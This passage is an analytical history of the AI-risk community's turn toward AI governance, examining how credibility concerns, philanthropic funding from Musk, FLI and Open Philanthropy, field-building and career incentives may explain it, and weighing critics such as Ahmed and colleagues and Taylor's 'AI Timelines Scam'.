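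To show that the search for credibility explains why governance work exists, one would want an example of someone who chose it over technical research because it was more respectable. Dafoe is a poor example. He already had a position at Yale and a respectable subject in peace between great powers. Many people still considered advanced AI an odd topic when he moved to it, so concern for his reputation would more likely have kept him where he was.

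Dafoe's concern for credibility shows in the slides he prepared for machine-learning researchers in 2017. The first point after the definition of AI governance, headed "Common Misunderstanding 1", was the belief that people who pay attention to a technology's risks must think that it does more harm than good, or that disaster is probable. Dafoe replied that paying attention implies only that there are risks which attention could reduce. He then listed familiar problems, such as fairness in hiring and lending, before he came to nuclear stability and mass surveillance. In a later slide he warned against being sure that something will happen, being sure that it won't, and treating uncertainty as a reason not to study it.

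The slides also date from the period when the field's name was changing. People at Asilomar still talked about "strategy", and 80,000 Hours was still using that word in 2018. Dafoe used "governance" for both the whole subject and one of the three parts of his research programme. The other two were "technical landscape" and "AI politics".

Dafoe gave no reason in the slides for replacing "strategy" with "governance." He may have wanted the work to seem more respectable, since "governance" was already an ordinary word in universities and ministries, while "strategy" can sound like one side's plan for winning. Or he may have thought "governance" described the work better, since he was proposing to study institutions and "strategy" had also covered advice to donors.

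The clearest statement that people avoided proposing restrictions came much later, in Katja Grace's December 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". Grace, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference and signed the 2015 letter, wrote that people worried about extinction from AI had mostly dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing it down. One objection she discussed, close to Karnofsky's fear, was that AI developers would react badly and that opposing them was uncooperative. Grace replied that fear of retaliation was a practical worry and should not be confused with a duty to cooperate. She also pointed out that societies had slowed or abandoned other technologies, so restraint was not as unrealistic as people assumed.

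Her essay argues for slowing AI down, so she had a reason to make the earlier silence look like a mistake. Some people avoided the idea because they expected it to fail, or because they thought a slowdown would give less careful developers the lead. They could sincerely believe either without being concerned about their reputation. Still, her impression fits what Karnofsky wrote six years earlier and the absence of any call for regulation in the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles.

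In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised both of those texts, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Russell and Bengio, who had signed the cautious letter of 2015, signed this one too.

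## New philanthropic money

In January 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, nearly six times what the AI safety field had spent in all of 2014. In 2019 a single grant for AI policy was more than five times the size of Musk's gift. Such sums raise the suspicion that people took up governance because someone would pay for it.

The suspicion that new philanthropic money explains the turn toward governance covers three separate claims. Money may have created an interest in governance where there was none. It may have expanded an existing interest by paying salaries. Or it may have selected among kinds of governance work, so that the kinds funders liked survived while others ended or never began.

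*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic chapter by Campos and Schiff, explains how donors in this field think about a grant's effect. If Alice gets money for a line of research, the effect is the difference between how far the research advances and how far it would have advanced without her. If ten other teams are already working on it, that difference may be tiny. By this standard, money created an interest in governance only if the recipients would otherwise have left the subject alone, and increased that interest if they would otherwise have done less work on it. To show that donors selected among proposals, one would also need to know about the proposals that nobody funded.

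### Musk's gift and the 2015 grant round

The ideas came before the money. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, which announced the first grant winners on 1 July 2015, Musk donated because so many AI researchers had signed the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference. In it, he says, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and adds that he agrees with them.

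The Future of Life Institute had organised the letter and was spending the money, so it had a reason to tell the story this way. Musk probably didn't need the letter to persuade him, since he had recommended *Superintelligence* the summer before and called for regulatory oversight that October. Either way, he was acting on other people's arguments. The research priorities that accompanied the letter became the basis of the grant programme, according to the institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016).

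The call for proposals also invited people to set up centres for AI policy and forecasting. GiveWell's overview of AI risk, from August 2015, lists the questions such a centre might answer. Rules could be global, national or internal to one organisation, could be mandatory or voluntary, and could apply to software, hardware, projects or individuals. Most of the work would be comparing policies, with detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each. Someone at the institute had therefore thought of hardware as a target for AI policy three years before *AI and Compute*, though only as one item in a list.

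About 300 applicants asked the Future of Life Institute for a total of nearly $100 million. The institute announced 37 awards worth about $7 million, although its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the total as $6.5 million.

This rush of applications is the best evidence that money created an interest, because few academics had worked on AI safety before. But most of that interest was technical. Exceptions included Peter Asaro's project on who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm and Heather Roff's on human control of AI weapons. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute proposed to use fault trees (diagrams of how separate events combine to produce a failure) to map the steps by which people might build superintelligence. He would then estimate how much each possible remedy, such as a government requirement to build in safety measures, would help. Baum's institute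 was already a strategy group, so in his case the money enlarged an existing interest.

### How Open Philanthropy joined in

Open Philanthropy was still closely tied to GiveWell in 2015, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes Open Philanthropy's part in the round in detail. Howie Lempel, a programme officer, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei. They concluded that Musk's gift, which would provide at most $6 million for this round, would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. Its staff attended the review panel in late June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel thought strongest. Good Ventures, the foundation that paid, dates the award to August 2015 on its grant page, *Future of Life Institute*.

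The institute had to pay out Musk's $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If it gave $500,000 of the first year's money to one-year projects, it would have $500,000 in each of the next two years with no project to spend it on. Open Philanthropy's contribution also let the institute fund shorter projects, and several applicants agreed to spread their work over a longer period.

Some of the round's effects on research were unintended. On the advice of AI experts, the organisers told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. GiveWell thought this might help explain why some strong applicants withdrew and why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. If budget guidance can shape a technical field by accident, a funder's deliberate preferences could presumably shape it more.

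The funder and the applicants also knew each other well. Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), helped run the round. He was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in GiveWell's decision and was also a research associate at FHI. At least five applicants had worked for FHI or had another formal link to it. Dewey later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, according to a later Open Philanthropy update on the grant.

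All this, which GiveWell disclosed voluntarily, fits the prediction that groups close to a funder would benefit first. It also makes the money explanation harder to test. In so small a circle, someone who informally suggests an idea may be an applicant one year and a grant-maker the next, so it is unclear whether the idea came from funders or applicants.

### The Oxford–Cambridge centre

The round's one award for a centre gave $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the total, to Nick Bostrom's Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. FHI at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge would run it together. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) puts the award at £1 million and describes the work as both technical and policy research.

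The proposal was quite explicit about governance. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes its abstract, which proposed to study the strategic implications of AI systems that surpass human abilities and the "policy responses that could best be used to mitigate the potential risks". Much of the law and economics at Puerto Rico had concerned driverless cars and jobs, but this grant, eight months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, funded work on the governance of superhuman AI.

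But FHI had published its race model in 2013 and *Superintelligence* in 2014, so the award can't have created its interest. The award was $1.5 million over three years, or $500,000 a year. If Oxford had kept it all, it would have added about half to FHI's annual budget, which was about $1 million in 2013. In the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom said that the money would let Oxford "expand its research in this area".

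### Open Philanthropy's governance grants

Around the end of 2020, Luke Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the organisation's record in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He listed every grant it had made at least partly for its effect on AI governance, and guessed how much of each had supported governance work. The counts below come from his list.

| Year | Grants | Over 90% governance | 35–90% governance | Under 35% governance |
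|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 | 0 | 3 |

The only grant in 2015 was the contribution to the Future of Life Institute's round. Muehlhauser estimated that less than 35 per cent of it, or under about $415,000, supported governance. The first grant mainly for governance went to George Mason University in 2016 for work by the economist Robin Hanson.

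Allan Dafoe's group is a good test of whether money created the interest. He started it at Yale in 2016, and the first Open Philanthropy grant for it on Muehlhauser's list dates from 2017. Early that year, Farquhar still described the Yale team as working for little or no salary. Open Philanthropy's money therefore cannot have started the group.

The hope of a grant may have made Dafoe's change of subject look less risky, but there is no sign that it prompted the change. A defender of the money explanation could argue that he expected grants, since anyone who read the Future of Life Institute's call in 2015 knew that somebody would pay for AI policy research, and in May 2016 Holden Karnofsky wrote publicly that he wanted more of it. By then, though, the survey of AI researchers that Dafoe co-wrote was already going out, and he had a post at Yale.

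After the group formed, Open Philanthropy funded Dafoe's work at Yale in 2017, his work at Oxford in 2018 and GovAI in 2020. In this case, the money seems to have expanded work that had already begun.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy also made a grant to OpenAI, which Campos and Schiff put at $30 million. Muehlhauser guessed that between 35 and 90 per cent of it supported governance, or $10.5 million to $27 million. Even the lower figure is bigger than Musk's gift. The grant is hard to classify because OpenAI was building advanced AI, and critics argued that the money had sped that work up. Others replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say in how the laboratory approached safety. How this grant is counted affects the total for governance spending in 2017 more than everything else in the sum.

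Not all the new money supported governance work. Timelines Wiki records that in 2017 several people who had got rich from cryptocurrency donated to MIRI, which kept to technical research.

Open Philanthropy funded the opening of CSET in 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years, or $11 million a year. That is more than seven times what Farquhar thought the whole field had spent on strategy in 2016. It is hard to imagine a centre of that size starting on volunteer labour, as the Yale group more or less did. The grant surely created CSET in the form it had in 2019, but its founders may already have been interested in the work.

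### How much of the spending was on governance?

Farquhar's early 2017 estimates are still the best series for the start of the governance turn. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists them first among earlier attempts to measure the field. The amounts are in millions of dollars, and the 2017 row is his forecast.

| Year | Technical safety | AI strategy | AI ethics | Outreach | Rationality training | Total |
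|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 2015 | 2.35 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.28 |
| 2016 | 4.66 | 1.50 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 6.56 |
| 2017 | 5.66 | 2.14 | 0.16 | 1.10 | no figure | 9.09 |

If strategy stands in for governance, its share of funding fell from 46 per cent in 2014 ($0.80 million of $1.75 million) to 23 per cent in 2016 ($1.50 million of $6.56 million). Its budget nearly doubled in those two years, while the technical budget grew almost fivefold. Farquhar writes that strategy budgets grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, but the table shows a rise of 61 per cent, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million. Either his text is out of date or he was thinking of 2015, when the rise was 16 per cent.

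The Oxford–Cambridge award, which went to people already working on strategy, may account for most of that 61 per cent. Farquhar assumed that holders of the Future of Life Institute's grants spent 37 per cent of their money in 2016. At that rate, the $1.5 million award would have provided $555,000 that year, close to the $570,000 rise in strategy spending. The match is partly coincidence, because the centre also did technical work and other strategy projects had grants too.

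The "strategy" category measures governance work poorly. It overcounts in 2014, when it meant FHI's research on the largest questions about humanity's future, much of which had little to do with governments or companies. The series also undercounts governance work because it omits near-term AI policy and would barely count an unpaid team, while high company salaries inflate the technical total and make governance look smaller by comparison.

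If ethics and outreach count as governance, governance's share of spending in 2016 rises from 23 to 28 per cent. Leaving out the companies' $1.60 million as well raises it to 38 per cent. That is still below the 46 per cent of 2014, when there was no company, ethics or outreach spending to adjust for. Counting spending on near-term policy could close the gap, but nobody seems to have a figure for it.

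### Did governance money run ahead of governance research?

A genealogy of the field from 2026 has a more striking result, which is that governance money ran ahead of governance publications. Its compiler gathered 323 dated events and 79 itemised grants worth about $764 million, and measured research by counting papers on the preprint server that computer scientists use. For each subject the compiler then worked out

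gap = log₂(papers ÷ (average papers per dollar × dollars))

A subject scores 0 if it has the average number of papers for its funding, and −1 if it has half that many. Governance had a negative score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field averages 10 papers per $1 million, and that governance has $60 million and 300 papers. The formula predicts 600 papers, so the gap is −1. Without one $55 million grant, the formula predicts only 50 papers, and the gap rises to about +2.6. A single grant the size of CSET's can therefore change whether a subject looks well funded or underfunded for the number of papers it has.

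Counting preprints also undercounts governance research, because political scientists and lawyers mostly publish in journals, books and reports. Dafoe's agenda, for example, came out as an Oxford report. The formula compares totals for the whole period, so it can't show timing, which "ran ahead" seems to describe. A negative gap would look the same if every paper had appeared before the first grant.

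The genealogy gives yearly figures for governance grants, which rise 46-fold from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But its account of that rise omits 2019, the year of CSET's $55 million grant. If the series started in 2019, it would show a fall. The result therefore gives almost no support to the idea that money came first and researchers followed it, though the compiler's claim could still be true. The compiler also warns that the paper counts are only a rough proxy.

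### What the main funder wanted

People may have taken up governance to please Open Philanthropy, but the funder had mixed views about it. GiveWell wrote in an August 2015 overview that "advocating for regulation would be premature", because people understood the risks and policy options so poorly. It guessed that technical research was particularly unlikely to lead to regulation, compared with work in law, policy and social science. If premature regulation had been Open Philanthropy's only concern, it would have funded only technical research.

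As a reason to go further, the same overview argued that the government might regulate AI anyway and that careful thought about policy would make bad rules less likely. Karnofsky made the same argument in his May 2016 post, where he also warned against early regulation.

In that post Karnofsky also said he saw few "shovel-ready" grants, which his staff could investigate and recommend quickly. Open Philanthropy had more money than its staff could direct, and he said AI was a bigger bet than its other causes mainly in terms of senior staff time. He warned that Open Philanthropy might not give large amounts for a long while. In 2016 the field's largest potential donor was looking for governance work to fund and finding little, so more money would not have made the field grow much faster that year.

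Karnofsky said he hoped to find institutions with strong policy expertise that would work through different scenarios for transformative AI and ask how governments, companies and individual researchers should respond in each. They would also work with machine-learning researchers to identify early signs of which scenario was coming. He suggested starting with nearer-term problems such as surveillance and drones. Much of this resembles Dafoe's 2018 agenda. Dafoe may have written what a funder had asked for, or the two may have arrived at similar lists because they talked to the same researchers.

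Muehlhauser's review explains why Open Philanthropy stayed cautious as it made more grants. For many policy goals, he wrote, it did not know whether success would be good or bad, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

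He gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. A second grant has the same chance of success but also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, so each unit costs twice as much. If the chance of harm rose to 40 per cent, the grant's expected value would be zero.

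Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in governance than in technical alignment. Open Philanthropy therefore tended to fund research into which goals were worth pursuing, advice to governments and companies, and career development. It also supported some advocacy for goals it had come to think were probably good, such as making people aware of how hard it is to be sure that an advanced AI system is safe. At the end of 2020 it still had no concrete list of such goals.

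Muehlhauser opened the review with a success story. In 1991 two American foundations paid for a task force whose work included a report on the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Its authors briefed two senators, who within weeks introduced a law to help dismantle and secure the weapons, and by 2013 the resulting programme had dealt with more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser said he wasn't recommending arms control for AI. But the success he described involved experts, a report and a private meeting with legislators, with no public campaign. Someone who admired that approach would naturally fund CSET, which he cited as an example of better-informed advice on competition between great powers.

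### Donors' preferences and borrowed ideas

Campos and Schiff make the broadest case for the influence of money. They regard 2015 as a turning point, when donors with weaker ties to MIRI arrived with far more money than the field had ever had. Influence moved from MIRI and its academic allies to people such as Karnofsky, Amodei and Paul Christiano, who expected AI to improve more gradually and thought the technical problem less hopeless. Gradual progress leaves time to learn about governance by trying it. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to the field, and they argue that this steady funding let the organisation express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many organisations at once.

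This is a persuasive account of power within the field, but its dates are a problem if it is meant to explain the governance turn. Campos and Schiff describe the earlier focus as mainly technical and place the large shift of effort towards policy after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. By their account, the new money mostly paid for work other than policy for seven years. The chapter's dates are also a little unreliable (it puts the publication of *Superintelligence* in 2013), so it is a safer guide to who had influence than to when they got it.

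The main reply is that the donors were funding ideas they had picked up from other people. GiveWell's 2015 overview supports this. It recommended *Superintelligence* and listed MIRI's strategy conversations of 2013 and 2014 among its sources. GiveWell had also paused its own investigation when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference, and waited to hear what people said there. Karnofsky's account of how he changed his mind shows that he needed years of argument before he gave anything.

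The reply works well against the claim that money created the interest in governance. It is weaker against the claim that money selected which ideas grew, since a donor can borrow all its ideas and still decide which ones get funding for staff and offices. One passage in the 2015 overview suggests that this happened. It says that AI could upset nuclear deterrence if one country expected another to gain a decisive military advantage from it. Amodei had told GiveWell that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. GiveWell added that such dangers had not been a major focus for MIRI or FHI, and that they might matter as much as losing control of an AI system.

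In 2015, then, the funder wanted something that the established groups were not supplying. Of the 22 grants through 2020 that Muehlhauser classed as more than 90 per cent governance, twelve went to organisations known for their work on security or foreign policy, including CSET, the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security. The emphasis on security might have emerged anyway, given China's 2017 AI plan and Washington's reaction to it, and Dafoe had studied war between great powers before he was offered any funding to work on AI. But a funder that cared mostly about jobs or biased software would surely have supported a different set of institutions.

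The rejected proposals from the 2015 round would settle the question, but GiveWell said it could not share them, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone asked for money to campaign for a licensing law and was turned down. Musk and Altman, the two best-known people calling for regulation at that time, did not need a grant to do it.

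## Field-building and career opportunity

People who call the governance turn opportunistic can mean, neutrally, that researchers and funders took up work that had become possible. They can also be making a criticism, that the movement chose governance because it offered influence, jobs and growth, and justified the choice afterwards.

Career guides and fellowships would exist in either case, so they aren't evidence for one over the other. The order of events is more useful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published their race model by October 2013, when there were hardly any jobs that the argument could be used to justify. The critical sense therefore doesn't explain where the idea came from, but it could still explain why the work grew, or why so many people who joined later found the argument convincing.

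### Growing a field on purpose

Field-building means using grants, fellowships, events and career advice to get more people working on a subject. In 2017 it was Open Philanthropy's basic plan for AI risk, as Dewey told an audience of effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. He thought a good outcome was much more likely if professionals had worked on transformative AI for years and criticised each other's ideas than if it arrived by surprise when hardly anyone had spent a career thinking about it. Open Philanthropy would therefore try to make the relevant fields larger and better.

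He also liked field growth because his colleagues could measure it. A funder can't run repeated trials of the next few centuries to see which grants help, but it can count researchers every year. He conceded it was "not a sure thing that field growth is the correct strategy".

A critic should start with that passage. A strategy field can grow from 20 people to 40 even if all the newcomers promote a policy that makes a race more likely. Dewey wanted quality as well as size, but quality is much harder to measure. A funder that judges itself by growth won't easily discover that a field should shrink.

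The rest of the talk fits the critical sense badly, because governance was the field Dewey knew least about how to grow. University departments already employed people with the skills for technical alignment research. Open Philanthropy could fund professors, who would take on students, and could support workshops at the conferences where those students published. It had made large grants to groups under Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and it was planning a fellowship for doctoral students. After a year of this work, technical field-building seemed more tractable to Dewey than before.

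For strategy work, Dewey wanted people who understood geopolitics, the history of technology, machine learning and the existing writing on AI risk, but he knew of no academic field that already contained them. Open Philanthropy was funding FHI, talking to government groups, think tanks and companies, and making a few trial grants to academics to see who would be productive. Dewey called these efforts "pretty scattered and experimental", and his "frank summary" was that "we're not really sure how to build this field".

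Machine learning offered more growth than governance did, and sooner, which suggests that growth was not the main aim. Dewey put strategic risks first in his talk because effective altruists had historically "less emphasized" them, and he cared about them because of the risks themselves. When someone asked how field-building would prevent an arms race, he answered that he didn't want people making up their strategies in a panic at the last minute, and that working out how rival groups could coordinate was a full-time job. "Since we don't know what to do," he said, "we should develop these experts."

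That last remark can sound like a plan to create jobs first and find something for people to do later. It seems more natural to read it neutrally, as coming from someone who had a problem and no answer. Because Dewey was recruiting, his enthusiasm is weaker evidence than his admission that the recruiting was going poorly.

### Dafoe's 80 per cent

Allan Dafoe later gave the critics a more useful statement than anything in Dewey's talk. In his 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, he guessed that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from something other than the research. He contrasted two ways of valuing a project. On the "product model", a funder pays for an answer to a question, as governments paid for COVID-19 vaccines. On the "field building model", most of the benefit comes from the project's effects on the people involved, who learn about the subject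 and meet each other. Junior researchers also get training and jobs, and thoughtful people acquire "intellectual authority and prestige". Dafoe thought the product accounted for a larger share of the value of technical safety research, but still less than half.

On this view, a report that nobody reads could be worth funding if its writer later advises a minister. Dafoe defended the idea with the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and sketched their effects on international politics, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race. But no plan from 1913 could have settled the negotiations of 1945 and 1946, which depended on bargaining between Washington and Moscow, the technical details of making a bomb, and individuals such as General Leslie Groves, who almost scuttled the most serious proposal for international control. Dafoe concluded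 that any detailed plan for controlling AI written many years ahead was almost certain to fail, but that trying to write one would still produce people who could adapt when the time came.

The argument is reasonable, but it was also convenient for someone who ran a centre that trained such people. If four-fifths of the value lies in careers and connections, outsiders cannot tell from the papers whether the money was well spent.

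### Recruits who were not engineers

By 2017 many effective altruists had come to think AI was among the most important problems in the world but could not do machine-learning research. A lawyer or a philosopher in that position could give money, retrain or work on something else. On 7 June 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017), which gave them another option by explaining how to make a career in the field.

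Brundage, who was then at FHI, described what people from different disciplines could bring to AI policy. Political scientists had already studied nuclear arms races and conflict in cyberspace. Lawyers could identify ways to influence AI development. Economists had game theory, and philosophers could frame vague questions rigorously. Experts in national security were in short supply. He advised all of them to read roughly three AI papers a week until they could hold a casual conversation with researchers at a conference, "even if you couldn't write a novel research paper yourself". He estimated that less than 10 per cent of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later, so newcomers would have little competition.

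Brundage wrote in the guide that careers in policy "require being opportunistic and making good use of connections". He advised readers to be ready to enter or leave government during big shifts in power, and said they might rise very quickly because so few people were qualified. This advice would be useful to someone motivated by either ambition or fear, so it is weak evidence about why anyone followed it.

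His other advice was more restrained. For the time being he expected research to do more good than advocacy, because there were few good proposals to advocate. He warned that people could easily do harm, for example by telling governments that AI would give them an advantage over their rivals without saying enough about cooperation. (80,000 Hours edited the guide afterwards, since it lists Dafoe's agenda of 2018, so a particular sentence may be later than 2017.)

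In answers for an appendix, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy suggested that self-directed people spend 50 to 500 hours on a question (about one to twelve weeks of full-time work) to see whether they could make progress. Asked to name three people who could supervise a doctorate in AI policy, he said he knew of very few who were taking students in the area, and that Dafoe would be the best bet.

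### Flynn's bottleneck

80,000 Hours promoted the guide with a podcast interview, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017). Less than four months later, FHI's main recruiter, Flynn (2017), wrote for the same audience in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that a large majority of interested people, "even extremely talented people", would find it difficult to contribute directly in the near term.

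Flynn blamed a shortage of what he called disentanglement research, which meant breaking large, confused questions into parts that ordinary specialists could study. For example, an economist couldn't start with the question of what the arrival of advanced AI might look like and which policies would help in each case, but could study the effect of a research subsidy in one well-described scenario. Flynn thought Nick Bostrom was superb at disentanglement and that almost nobody else was. His best advice for attempting it was to read around, find a topic and "do magic", and he had tried it himself and failed.

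Without that work, policy was mostly stuck. Flynn did not know whether governments should want tighter or looser intellectual property law for machine learning, a national AI laboratory or strict liability for accidents. He counted three, perhaps four, recommendations that anyone could safely make to a government:

- fund safety research;
- commit to developing AI for the common good;
- avoid arms races;
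- more tentatively, set up joint research projects between governments in fairly neutral countries.

FHI was also short of managers and administrators, and needed to fill four operations posts within a few months. Such a post could lead to strategy work, as it had for Flynn. About two years earlier, he had flown from the United States at four days' notice to spend three weeks as FHI's temporary office manager, and he was now project manager of its AI strategy programme.

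Flynn's account seems to contradict Seb Farquhar, who earlier the same year had blamed the slow growth of non-technical work on a shortage of applicants. They were probably counting different people. Plenty of clever generalists wanted to help, and Flynn found their talent "astounding and humbling", but very few of them could define their own research questions, and there were hardly any senior people to define questions for the rest.

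Flynn told most of his readers that there was no work for them, which a recruiter for a movement bent on growth would be unlikely to do. But his advice on what to do in the meantime supports the critical sense better than anything else written at the time. He told readers to put themselves in positions of influence, above all in the United States federal government but also in technology companies, lobbying and party politics, so that they could mobilise quickly once the strategic questions had answers. They were to gain influence before there were proposals to promote, though the worry that the proposals were meant to address came before both. He later marked the essay as no longer endorsed.

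### Kingdon's policy window

The American political scientist John Kingdon called the kind of moment Flynn was preparing people for a "policy window". His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington, describes three streams that run more or less separately.

- The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials have come to think they should do something about.
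- The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have been refining, often for years, whether or not anyone in power wants them.
- The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and the national mood.

A policy window opens when an event in the problem or politics stream makes action possible, and it usually closes soon afterwards. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has come up. In his account of urban public transport, supporters presented the same proposal first as a cure for traffic jams, then as a cure for pollution and later as a way to save energy.

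Critics accuse AI governance of roughly that, but in 2017 its supporters were in the opposite position. They had held the same worry for years and had almost nothing to propose. People such as Dafoe and Flynn were trying to develop proposals for what Kingdon calls the policy stream.

The other two streams were not much help either. The White House report of 2016 and China's plan of 2017 show that governments had become interested in AI, but the White House had set superintelligence aside. Someone who replied to Flynn's essay and claimed an inside view of Washington wrote that policymakers there had paid little attention to AlphaGo but had certainly noticed Vladimir Putin's remark about ruling the world. The same person thought that effective altruists should not wait for certainty and needed to "claim a seat at the table or risk being sidelined", because less careful people would gain influence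 by making recommendations in the meantime.

An open policy window does not explain well why the turn began around 2016, at least for policies on catastrophic risk. The expectation of a future window explains more. Suppose, for illustration, that a window has a 10 per cent chance of opening in any given year and closes within the year, and that training takes five years. Over the next ten years, someone who is already trained has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being in place for at least one window. Someone who starts training today has five useful years and a 41 per cent chance. Someone who waits for a window to open before starting will miss it. People therefore have a reason to train for government work before they know what to propose, whether or not a job there appeals to them.

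80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) encouraged a significant number of people to build expertise in American policy. A policy window opened after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, interest in regulating AI grew and parts of the community may have begun to agree on some ideas, although much uncertainty remained about the best strategies. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide 80,000 Hours published in November 2025, lists preparing for unpredictable policy windows as one of five rules for having an impact.

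### What the critics studied

The most systematic criticism is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Ahmed and colleagues wrote after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly a source of large grants, collapsed in November 2022. The paper examines the field's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. It argues that several overlapping communities had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In its account, recruiting and research sustain each other, because the forums lead people into careers that produce papers, and people on the forums then cite those papers as reasons for others to join. The notes to the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and partly rooted in American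 hostility to China.

This kind of loop can make a belief look better supported than it is, because each new member counts as another person who has been convinced. The usual safeguard is a reviewer from another field who gains nothing if this one grows. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related criticism, that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

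But Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community develops and maintains itself, not why some of its members chose governance. The loop would work equally well for technical research, and the paper opens with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence*, joins a technology company and builds language models. Something must also start the loop, and a sound argument could do that just as well as an unsound one.

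Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, mostly with money from Open Philanthropy. Critics feared that such fellows would draw Congress's attention away from the harms AI was already causing. The report is good evidence that by 2023 philanthropists were funding jobs for AI-risk advisers in and around government, much as Flynn had hoped.

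The practice was not new. Brundage had recommended the Science and Technology Fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which he called a well-established way for recent PhDs to gain policy experience. Critics can fairly answer that those fellowships cover every branch of science, while Horizon's main funder had a definite view about which AI risks mattered most. This objection concerns how much influence one donor should have, and it would apply even if everyone involved had been sincere.

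### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, argued in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" that social pressures distort people's beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive. They push people to predict too early a date, she argued, because a project that promises results within a few years raises more money than one that doesn't. In 2009, for example, the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his team would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union put more than a billion euros into the project that followed.

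Fear can also help researchers raise money. Japan began an ambitious computing programme in 1982, and ten years later some American computer scientists admitted privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat in order to win government support for their research. Taylor thought warnings about a rival's AI worked similarly, as an implied "moral claim to resources". She also thought secrecy made the problem worse, because outsiders cannot check a forecast if its supporters say publishing their reasons would be dangerous.

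Taylor called her evidence highly suggestive but did not claim that most of the people involved were consciously lying, which is why the first commenters objected to the word "scam". One said that the same method could produce an equally persuasive essay about bias toward long timelines, or about almost anything else. Another pointed out that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who had seen the field lose its funding after earlier hype and feared losing it again. On this account, researchers' concern for respectability led them to forecast longer timelines, the opposite of the effect attributed to money.

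One commenter said that most of the people they knew who argued for short timelines worked in non-profits. Another replied that non-profits and academics have even more incentive than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous, because universities and think tanks sell advice. In this commenter's view, it is excellent advertising for them to claim that a new technology brings great opportunities and risks and that society needs guidance to govern it. The commenter added that the claim might still be true.

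That addition matters because an incentive to make a claim is a reason to check it, and people can now check the claims against AI's later progress. About six years later, a commenter returned to the discussion to admit having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects and to say that its boosters had been right about the direction. This does not prove that the boosters had good motives, since people who habitually exaggerate are sometimes right. Even if Taylor was right about timelines, short timelines favour quick projects of any kind, so the bias she described would not explain a preference for governance.

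### From 2023 back to 2015

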